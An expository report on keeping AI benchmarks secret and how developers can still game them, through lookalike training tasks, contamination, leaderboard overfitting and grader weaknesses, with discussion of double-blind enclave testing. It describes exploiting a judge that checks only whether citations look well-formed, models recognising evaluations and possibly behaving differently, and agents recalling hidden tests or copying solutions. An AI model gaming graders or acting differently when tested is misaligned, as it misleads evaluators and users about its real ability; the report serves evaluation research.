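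A developer could use this documentation to build a close imitation of the test. It could download public budget spreadsheets, write questions of all five types and calculate the answers with a short program. It could then run its agent on the questions in Stirrup, with the real instructions and grader. Most of this practice would make the agent better at analyzing spreadsheets, which is what the test is supposed to measure, so it would hardly count as gaming.

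The grading instructions for AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work, are easier to exploit. The model that checks an agent's work against the rubric never sees the source files that the work cites, so its published instructions are to judge citations by whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed". A developer who reads this could train an agent to add precise-looking references whether or not the cited file supports the statement. Checks on particular facts would still catch wrong figures, and nothing on the page suggests that any developer has tried this. But the trick would work on every secret task that asks for citations, even if the developer knew none of the tasks.

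Harvey LAB-AA, a test with 120 private legal tasks, guards against this with a second check that compares each document the agent produces with the source files. A task scores zero if the agent made up anything important. But according to the documentation, this check ignores references to statutes and case law. Law firms can learn from this that a good score doesn't mean the case law is accurate, but developers can also learn where invented references are least likely to lower a score.

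Artificial Analysis also names the models that judge both tests. A developer can use the same models to grade its agent's practice work and train the agent to raise its grades. If a judge scores long reports with many headings higher, for example, the agent will learn to write them, even if a human manager would rather read one page.

### How developers can generate lookalike tasks

The two earlier versions of the ARC benchmark are the clearest example of a secret set that public samples made easier to prepare for. In each puzzle, a few pairs of colored grids show a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles are the same, so memorizing the public ones isn't enough. But a developer can train a model on imitations, and ARC Prize Foundation describes the steps:

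1. The developer shows a model the public puzzles and asks it to write more of the same kind.
2. The model tries to solve the new puzzles and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the solutions. This is easy with ARC, because a grid is either exactly right or wrong.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
5. The improved model goes through the same steps again and can now solve some puzzles that were too hard for it before.

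The Foundation believes that this loop can produce millions of tasks, and a simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose each puzzle combines three rules from a stock of 100, such as "mirror the shape" or "fill the enclosed area". There are *K* = 161,700 such combinations. If a developer generates *n* puzzles at random, the share of combinations that never appear is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/K}.$$

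Generating 100,000 puzzles leaves about 54% of the combinations uncovered, and generating a million leaves only 0.2%. If the secret puzzles combine four rules instead of three, there are 3.9 million combinations, and a million generated puzzles leave 77% of them uncovered. Real models need less practice than this, since they can often combine familiar rules in new ways. But if the secret puzzles use rules from outside the stock, generating more puzzles from the stock doesn't cover them. This is why the Foundation advises testers to make private sets differ in kind from anything they have published, as it did for ARC-AGI-3.

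Training on imitations of a test's questions does not guarantee a high score. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model that it trained on generated puzzles and trained further during the test. The model solved 24% of the private puzzles, but the grand prize required 85%.

The loop works only if the model already knows something about the field and its answers can be checked reliably. Testers also favor domains with easily checked answers, so they are most likely to withhold the domains where lookalike training is easiest.

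### The color code in Gemini 3's reasoning

Gemini 3 Deep Think matched ARC's digits to the correct colors, although the prompt didn't include the color code. The Foundation quotes this line from the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A model that picked two different colors at random from ARC's ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The match also doesn't come from the text terminal color codes, the most familiar numbering of colors in computing, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model must have learned ARC's color code and identified the format.

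ARC's color code is public, and a model could learn it from papers and programs about ARC without training on any generated puzzles. Knowing the code is therefore no evidence that the model had seen the private puzzles. It also doesn't show how much the model's score benefited, because knowing that 3 means green helps little in finding the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle. The Foundation needs other evidence for its claim that dense practice had replaced reasoning on the private puzzles.

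One way to test whether a model relies on the puzzles' familiar form would be to present the same private puzzles with letters in place of digits. A clear drop in the score would suggest that it does. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a developer who generates millions of puzzles can easily vary the symbols too.

### Training data for named benchmarks

A developer can buy lookalike tasks instead of generating them. Toloka, a company that sells training data, states in its catalogue which benchmarks each product "maps to". It offers 1,000 command-line tasks for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 1,500 scientific programming problems for SciCode, in the file format that SciCode's harness uses. Its simulated companies map to AutomationBench and to τ³, a successor of *τ-bench*. Artificial Analysis uses a private part of AutomationBench for its index, so developers can in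 effect buy practice for a secret test.

The company says that such practice teaches real skills. After it trained Qwen3.5-27B on 1,540 of its office tasks, the model's success rate on τ³'s retail tasks rose from 77.6% to 86.8%. The model also looked up the relevant rules before making its first change in 81.5% of unfamiliar tasks, up from 49.6%. Checking the policy before paying a claim is useful outside the test too, so part of the improvement is probably real.

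But Toloka also reports that the gains were largest where its training environments matched the benchmark's work, which would also be true if the training didn't help with other work. The figures are self-reported and sometimes inconsistent. Toloka says partial credit on AutomationBench as a whole rose from 30.5% to 41.6%, but it puts the gain at 3.4 points, and elsewhere it gives the same two percentages for customer support alone. The share of AutomationBench tasks the model fully completed rose only from 5.6% to 6.8%.

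### Five types of contamination

Keeping the questions secret thus leaves several ways for information about a test to reach a model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort these into five types according to what it would take to prevent each one:

- **Direct contamination** means that the test questions are in the training data, even if someone has reworded or translated them. A web crawler that copies a public benchmark causes this type.
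- **Derivative contamination** means that the training data contains the material from which someone wrote the questions. A private test of clinical genetics may use case reports that are freely available online.
- **Temporal contamination** means that the model knows how things turned out. A question may ask which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence from before the discovery, but a model with later training data can simply recall the answer.
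- **Distributional contamination** means that the questions are new but follow a familiar pattern. A model may solve newly written word problems and then fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant remark.
- **Acquired contamination** means that a system obtains the answers during the test itself.

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. The insurer's test could still suffer from derivative contamination. If the tester writes secret claims tasks from published court rulings, a model may already know the outcomes from the rulings. Keeping the whole domain secret wouldn't help, because the rulings are probably in the training data. Naming the source makes this worse, because a developer can then collect every ruling of that kind.

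The claim is less convincing for distributional contamination. A developer can deliberately practice a pattern only if it knows or guesses the pattern, so publishing little about a private set makes this harder, and withholding the whole domain makes it harder still. Distributional contamination is also difficult to distinguish from ordinary learning. An insurance adjuster who has seen a thousand hail claims recognizes the pattern of the next one, and the insurer would call that experience. Angulo and colleagues accept that whether such familiarity counts as contamination depends on which ability the score is supposed to measure. They ask evaluators to decide before the test which changes to a question should make no difference, then report the scores with and without those changes.

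### An audit of what evaluators disclose

Angulo and colleagues also checked whether readers can learn from published evaluations which types of contamination the evaluator had dealt with. The audit covered 38 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that companies publish about new models), 19 benchmark papers and seven reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped to design the study looked at the first ability score in each document. They recorded whether the document reported each of eight things in full, in part or not at all.

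Only 5% of the documents fully described a measure against direct contamination, 8% against temporal contamination, 8% against distributional contamination, and none against derivative contamination. Acquired contamination was possible in 21 of the evaluations, and one document fully described a measure against it. No document dealt with all five types. The system cards did worst, since none fully reported any of the eight items. This comparison may be a little unfair, because a system card can cover dozens of evaluations and the coders examined only the first.

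The coders often disagreed. The study measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. When one coder went through five documents a second time, agreement between the two rounds was 0.84.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when almost every entry is the same. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents but had a kappa of 0, because nearly all the codes were "not at all". A measure that is less sensitive to this problem gives 0.89. But the same measure gives only 0.50 for acquired contamination, where the coders couldn't agree on which evaluations the question applied to. The share of documents with a full description ranges from 0% to 45%, depending on how one settles their disagreements. The audit is therefore good evidence that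 evaluators rarely discuss derivative contamination, but it provides very little evidence of how often they report on acquired contamination.

### Models that recite public tests

Direct contamination still happens on a large scale when testers publish their questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced four programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval in their original order, including the misspelling "examble".

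The researchers counted a question as recited only if the model reproduced all of it, with its options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's scores with every recited question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval recited | OpenBookQA recited | GSM8K recited | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
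| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The recitations are strong evidence that these questions were in its training data, since nobody could guess the exact wording and spelling mistakes of a long list of problems. (One benchmark is an exception. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in a single word, so a model that sees one can often write the other, and all four models "recited" about 13% of it.)

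The adjusted scores are harder to interpret. They treat ERNIE as unable to solve any question it can recite, which is surely too harsh. On GSM8K, its score fell from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the questions still counted, and it got about 86% of those right. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it got about 97% of the remaining questions right. Either ERNIE is good at these questions without reciting them, or it had memorized many of the remaining ones too and the method missed them. The data fit both explanations, so the adjusted average is a lower limit, not an estimate of ERNIE's score on new questions.

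Scoring rules can leak, as questions can. Terminal-Bench scores command-line work with tests that are hidden from the agent during the task, although the benchmark's files are public. Qin and colleagues ran the agent Kimi-K3.1-Pro once on each of 63 tasks. In nine of them, it stated a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions or in anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so in one task.

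Some of these rules could be educated guesses. In one task, the agent had to harmonize a melody in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the ranges of the four voices that the hidden test used, but harmony textbooks give such ranges too. An earlier audit, which Qin and colleagues cite, found stronger evidence against guessing. When the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the agent kept following the old rule. An agent that was guessing at sensible requirements should have followed the new instructions.

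### Recognizing a test from its published form

Knowing the form of a test can be enough to raise a score without practice on its content. The best-known case is Volkswagen's. The US Environmental Protection Agency measured cars' emissions in a laboratory, where each car followed a published schedule of speeds on rollers. In September 2015, the agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognize this test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

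The laboratory results were accurate for those conditions, so repeating the same test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers from West Virginia University found the high emissions by measuring cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers needed to know only the published test procedure, not which car the agency would test or when.

AA-AnalystAgent is a secret test, but every task begins with the same published instructions. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers could easily detect these instructions and give those requests extra computing time. Its customers would then get a less reliable agent than the score suggests. There is no evidence that any company does this.

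A language model can learn from its training data what tests look like, so it can recognize one without help from a dishonest engineer. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models recognized tests of agents more easily than chat tests.

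The collection included ordinary benchmarks, so the 0.83 isn't specific to safety tests, and newer models may well do better. The experiment also measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they then behave differently. A change in behavior would matter most in safety tests, where a model that recognizes the test could avoid the behavior the tester is looking for. But it could also affect the insurer, if an agent checks its work more carefully whenever a claim looks like a test question.

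Testers can make a test harder to recognize by rewording the instructions and using the same harness as customers. The insurer can go further and mix old claims whose settlements are known into the agent's normal workload, much like measuring a car's emissions on the road. These changes make results harder to compare. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and settings so that differences in score come from the models, and a tester who varies the instructions has to run more tasks to get the same precision.

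### What a tester can document safely

Much of what users need to know about a secret test would do little to help a developer game it. This includes the number of tasks and domains, the number of attempts at each task, the spread of results and the measures against contamination. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form for publishing such facts with every score. Evaluators may answer "unknown", which is often the only honest answer about a model whose training data is secret. Outsiders can't verify the answers, but the form makes omissions obvious.

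The tester can also name the ability without naming the tasks. An insurer who reads "applying written rules to office cases with several documents" will know roughly what the score measures, and a developer who prepares for it thoroughly will have built a better agent. But the insurer still won't know whether the test included any insurance claims. The tester can reveal that once the developer can no longer change the system, though the domain is then no longer secret from the next developer.

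Sample tasks are riskier because developers can use them to create lookalike training tasks. A tester can publish samples that explain the format but are deliberately unlike the secret tasks. ARC Prize Foundation does this with ARC-AGI-3. It also identifies each environment publicly by a four-character code and keeps the longer, informal names private because they might hint at the goal or the rules. Readers can't judge the test from such samples, though. Someone who tries a few easy ones may wonder why models score so badly on the secret tasks, so the tester should state clearly that the samples are unrepresentative.

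Users can see the tasks in full later if the tester releases them after retiring them. Artificial Analysis did part of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It had published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, and it removed all 600 from the next version. Releasing old tasks also lets outsiders look for mistakes, and even a careful test can contain many. When the company revised AA-LCR, a public set of 100 questions about long documents, it corrected 16 of the answers. If a set stays secret forever, users have to trust the tester to find such errors. But testers should assume that released tasks will end up in training data and that people will imitate them, so the next secret set needs different kinds of tasks, not just reworded ones.

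It is less clear whether testers should publish a task generator. Angulo and colleagues recommend it, because anyone can then create fresh questions after the old ones have leaked. But it also gives developers unlimited practice questions from the same source as the test, so they don't have to imitate samples. The decision should depend on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that a system can add up invoices, practicing on a million generated invoices is a legitimate way to learn. But ARC and withheld domains are meant to test whether a system can handle unfamiliar work, and publishing the generator makes that work familiar.

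Keeping the format secret also favors developers who have taken the test before or who know the people running it. They will learn the format anyway, and the earlier experiments with multiple-choice questions suggest that practice with a format can raise a score by ten points or more. Publishing the format and the basic harness gives everyone the same chance to practice. Users rarely need the exact wording of the prompts or the grader's detailed instructions to interpret a score, but a developer would need them to recognize the test or exploit the grader. The tester can show them to an independent auditor straight away and publish them when the test is retired.

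## Keeping a test secret while using it

A tester who publishes nothing about its secret tasks still reveals a little information with every score. Suppose the secret test has 100 insurance claims and a developer submits 20 variants of its agent, each with a true accuracy of 70% and making its mistakes independently of the others. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the best of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The best variant will therefore score about 78.6%, or 8.6 points too high. If the developer publishes only that score, an insurer will expect a much better agent than it gets, even though none of the test claims leaked.

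With ten times as many variants, the error would grow only to about 12 points. Real variants also tend to fail on the same tasks, because they usually share an underlying model. If any two variants' scores have a correlation of 0.75, the error for 20 variants halves to 4.3 points. A larger test reduces the error more. With 10,000 claims and independent mistakes, the best of 20 variants would score less than one point too high.

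The error can grow much faster if the developer uses earlier scores to design the next agent. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose each of the 100 claims should be either approved or denied. The developer submits 100 agents that decide at random, but always make the same decision on the same claim. It keeps the agents that scored at least 50% and combines them into one agent that follows the majority. On average, the agents it kept were right slightly more than half the time, so the combined agent will be right on about 70% of the secret claims, but only about half of any other claims.

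Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 secret answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score rose far above 50%, while the combined submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a developer who keeps every change that raises the score and drops every change that lowers it is doing something similar, only more slowly. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes how information can also spread between developers, because each published model carries some information about the test set, which newer models then inherit.

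### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

There are two classic ways for a tester to return less information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout, which needs both public practice claims and secret claims from the same source. It works as follows:

1. The developer submits an agent, and the tester scores it on both sets.
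2. The tester compares the difference between the two scores with a threshold, such as one percentage point, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the tester returns the score on the practice claims. The developer could have calculated that score itself, so it learns only that the agent has not overfitted noticeably.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the tester returns the secret score with some random noise added. It also deducts one from a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
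5. When the budget runs out, the tester stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But for 20 agents, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 1.1 million secret cases, even with a budget of one. The method may well work with far fewer, but the proof does not cover a test of 100 claims.

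The reusable holdout is also a poor fit for withheld domains. If the practice tasks are insurance claims and the secret ones are payroll, an agent that hasn't overfit can easily score 15 points higher on one than on the other. The tester would treat this gap as overfitting and use up the budget on such agents.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder doesn't need a public set. It is a rule for updating a leaderboard:

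1. The tester keeps a record of the developer's best published score.
2. When the developer submits a new agent, the tester scores it on the secret tasks.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than a set margin, the tester publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise, the tester just repeats the old record.

A developer can't learn from small ups and downs it never sees. For *k* submissions and *n* secret cases, the worst-case error of the Ladder is of the order

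$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}, \quad\text{compared with at least}\quad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

for an ordinary leaderboard under the attack with random agents. The number of submissions hardly matters in the first formula because it appears only inside a logarithm.

The margin can be hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A new submission has to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two. When they applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a contest to predict photo quality, the rankings were almost the same as the official ones. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated attack, in which its error stayed small.

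The Ladder doesn't solve the problem of the 20 equal variants. In that case, the automatic margin would be about 6.5 points. If the first variant scored exactly 70%, there would still be a roughly three in four chance that at least one of the other 19 would beat it by more than the margin. A developer can also get around the Ladder by using several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of secret cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores of all teams, so extra accounts don't help.

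A simpler remedy for a small test is to score the winner again on fresh tasks. The best of the 20 variants would average 70% on 100 new claims, because its luck on the first 100 doesn't carry over. The tester has to write twice as many tasks, and the developer must not get a second try.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Choosing the best of many variants was common practice on Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential leaderboards. Anyone can enter a prompt there, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The questions are new every day, so nobody can memorize them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that the organizers had allowed a few companies to test many variants privately and publish only the best result.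 Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Luck probably explains only a small part of what a company gains this way. If each of 27 equally good variants got 3,000 votes, the luckiest one's win rate would be about 1.8 percentage points too high. But the variants were surely not equally good. A company can try different tones and answer lengths, then release the variant voters like best. That variant really is better at pleasing Arena voters, but this may be of little use to an insurer.

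Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that training on Arena data helps with similar prompts, but not whether it makes the model better or worse at anything else.

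Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Cohere launched private variants for the study. The researchers disclose both facts, and their main recommendations would make sense whoever proposed them. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Just knowing the number of variants would help the insurer a lot, because a reader who knows that 78.6% is the best of 20 scores can discount it.

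### Little overfitting in Kaggle competitions

Evidence from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, suggests that repeated scoring often causes less overfitting than the theory allows. During a competition, teams see their scores on one part of the secret data, and the final ranking uses another part. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the rankings from the two parts in more than a hundred competitions. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the public scores a remarkably good indicator of the final order and describes this as surprising.

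One plausible reason is that competing models often make the same mistakes, which leaves less room for one of them to get lucky. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) is named after this explanation, and Blum and Hardt saw that the best submissions to the photo contest tended to fail on the same photos. Another plausible reason, they point out, is that a team is in effect following the Ladder voluntarily if it uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest model clearly beats its last one.

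The result is reassuring for large tests, but it doesn't carry over easily to secret tests of agents. The photo contest used 3,600 photos for its public score. With the same success rate, a test of 100 claims has a standard error six times as large, so luck can have much more influence on which model a developer selects. In Kaggle competitions, both parts of the secret data also come from the same source, so Roelofs and colleagues' study can't show whether a winning model would do well in another domain.

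*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies programs that try many settings for a model and keep the ones with the best validation score. About 40% of the tuning runs showed some "overtuning", in which the search moved to settings that had better validation scores but did worse on new data.

### Who sees the questions

If a company runs its model on its own servers, the tester has to send every question through them, so the company could see more than the scores. This is why ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its test sets "semi-private". The company can promise not to store the questions, but the tester can't check.

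When Scale AI, a company that sells training data and model evaluations, launched a set of private leaderboards, it claimed in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) that its datasets "can't be gamed". But a footnote limited entry to models tested the first time their developer encountered the prompts, because after that the developer might have logged them. Scale AI allowed exceptions for major launches and showed those entries in gray with a warning.

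A withheld domain is hard to reuse. Once a claims agent has processed a few payslips on the developer's servers, the developer can find out that the secret domain is payroll. It doesn't have the correct answers, but it can hire payroll clerks to help prepare the agent's next version. A tester who can't rule out logging should therefore assume that a domain stays secret from each developer for only one test.

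The developer may also have paid for the test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard original math problems from the research organization Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so OpenAI can see part of a test that is private for most people.

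This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose among model variants, so a single score for the whole set would mean something different for OpenAI than for its competitors. The held-back problems give a fairer comparison, though OpenAI receives those questions too whenever Epoch AI tests a model on OpenAI's servers. It doesn't receive the answers. Withholding them matters more here than in payroll because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve.

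### The double-blind pilot

The alternative used to be for the company to hand over the model, which few companies will do with a valuable one. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a third option, in which the model answers the questions on a sealed computer that neither side can look into. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as the Singapore AI Safety Institute; OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI); and MLCommons, which produces benchmarks.

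The sealed computer is a secure enclave. Its processor encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key that never leaves the hardware, so even the owner of the data center can't read it. The chip also signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a test works:

1. One side starts the enclave, and both sides check that the signed hash matches the software they agreed on.
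2. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that fits the other's.
3. The company uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each side also uploads its code, and may black out parts that contain trade secrets. The enclave checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them.

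The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI tested it on prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from MLCommons' safety benchmark AILuminate and covering hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

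The protection depends on trust in the hardware manufacturer and the cloud provider, who could break it if they worked together. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. They also acknowledge that the model needed some proprietary code that the team couldn't replace with open software, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google had inspected. The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can run such a test with a commercial model, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave from another cloud provider, running code that outsiders can rebuild and check, would give a much stronger guarantee.

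Even a perfect enclave protects only the questions. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts alongside 12,000 private ones, so the domain was public from the start, and any company can prepare for this type of test despite the sealed hardware. An enclave also doesn't prevent leakage through scores. A company that tests 20 variants in it and publishes the best one gains the same 8.6 points by luck. Customers also can't be sure that the model on sale is the one that was uploaded unless someone compares the two.

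The method could still be very useful for withheld domains. If the insurer's tester ran the payroll tasks in an enclave and reported only an overall score, the developer wouldn't learn that the tasks were about payroll, and the tester could use the domain again. The agent would need a general interface, such as a plain file system, because a mock interface with fields for wages and tax codes would reveal the domain.

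Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and the team has yet to show that the method works for the largest models, which need many processors.

### Errors in secret and public tests

Even when a test is kept perfectly secret, outsiders can't check its questions for mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, bringing the final count to 42% of the set.

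If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly loses the point. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the benchmark's answers were corrected, while the rankings stayed broadly the same. Digital Applied is an agency with no special access to the data, but errors that affect all models alike would be expected to produce this pattern. In a secret claims test, such errors would therefore distort an agent's success rate more than its rank.

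Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that they are sound, though. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for the older benchmark, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the whole set), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the remaining 445 tasks as closely, so more of the tasks may be broken.

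Some of the tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular function name. Others are too lenient and accept incomplete work. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, so they must have passed some of the roughly 30% that were broken. They may have benefited from lenient tests, or known the required details from seeing the project's code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

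The 42% and 30% figures don't show that secret tests contain more errors than public ones, because the two reviews used different standards and advanced math is harder to check than code. Secrecy does limit who can find the errors. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent check of the whole public set and concludes that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have done the same for FrontierMath. Openness made the errors in SWE-Bench Pro easier to find, but they stayed in the benchmark. According to the post, its writer reported the problem to the maintainers and got no reply.

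### Testers with something to sell

When only the tester can see the questions, readers also have to trust the tester's motives. Scale AI funded and built its own private leaderboards, and it announced them in the same post as a commercial evaluation platform. It also sells services to some of the companies it ranks. In 2024, it promised to have outside organizations review its work. That is the right response to this conflict of interest if the reviewers can see the questions and publish their findings.

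In October 2026, Scale AI and a center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes the company's head of policy, Max Fenkell, as saying that Scale AI could build such tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cares about. A company that hopes to sell more secret tests has a reason to emphasize how unreliable public ones are, although plenty of evidence supports the claim here. The government chose the subject, so neither the model developers nor Scale AI could pick a convenient one. It would be sensible for the insurer, too, to have some say in which domains its tester uses.

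Secrecy also prevents others from repeating the result. Epoch AI reduces this problem by publishing its prompt, its code, and records of how models handled the public questions. Outsiders can repeat the procedure, but they can't confirm the official score. There are only 12 public problems, and a model's score on them can have a standard error of up to 14 points, so even a large mistake in the official score could go unnoticed.

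### Auditors, delayed publication and rotating sets

A trusted auditor can check the questions before anyone relies on the score, and doesn't need to check all of them. Errors affected 42% of FrontierMath's original problems, so a competent review of ten chosen at random would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one faulty problem. Even for problems this hard, that would probably have taken a few weeks of expert time at most. The auditor should publish the sample size and the number of errors, since readers learn very little from a bare statement of approval.

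Auditors may depend on the tester for their next contract, and each additional person who sees the questions could leak them. AI models can now do much of the checking instead, as Epoch AI's review shows. But a tester who runs such a review on a company's servers may give the company both the questions and the answers, which is worse than running the test there. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own computer avoids this.

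Publishing the tasks after they are retired comes too late for anyone who has already relied on the scores, and the tasks can no longer serve as a secret test. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest whose organizers hesitated before releasing all 818,238 of their simulated collisions, 250,000 of which participants had received for training. The release gave later researchers much more data but left no secret portion for an independent check on overfitting. A tester who plans to publish can post a hash of the questions and answers before the first test. Once both are published, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the tester hasn't changed them.

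With rotating sets, the tester replaces the questions after each round, so what developers have learned about the old ones soon loses its value. But scores from different rounds are hard to compare. Suppose one agent gets 70% on 100 claims in spring and another gets 76% on 100 new claims in the fall. The 6-point difference has a standard error of about 6.3 points from chance alone, and the new claims may also have been easier. The tester can correct for difficulty by running the older agent on the new claims, if the developer still offers it.

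Rotating in new claims is practical, but rotating in whole new domains is much less so. An insurer that buys one agent needs an auditor more than rotation, because a single round of testing reveals little about the test if each developer may submit only one version. A public leaderboard that will run for years has to replace its tasks, and it may as well publish the old ones, since developers have probably seen them by then.

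## What the gap between public and withheld scores shows

A tester who publishes some tasks and withholds others gets two scores for each system. If the claims agent completes 80% of the public claims and 60% of the withheld ones, gaming may not account for the whole 20-point gap. The withheld claims may be harder, or they may come from a different source, such as a state with its own insurance rules. With small sets, a gap of several points can arise by chance. The developer may also have run the public claims in a harness it had tuned for its agent, while the tester ran the withheld ones in a plain one.

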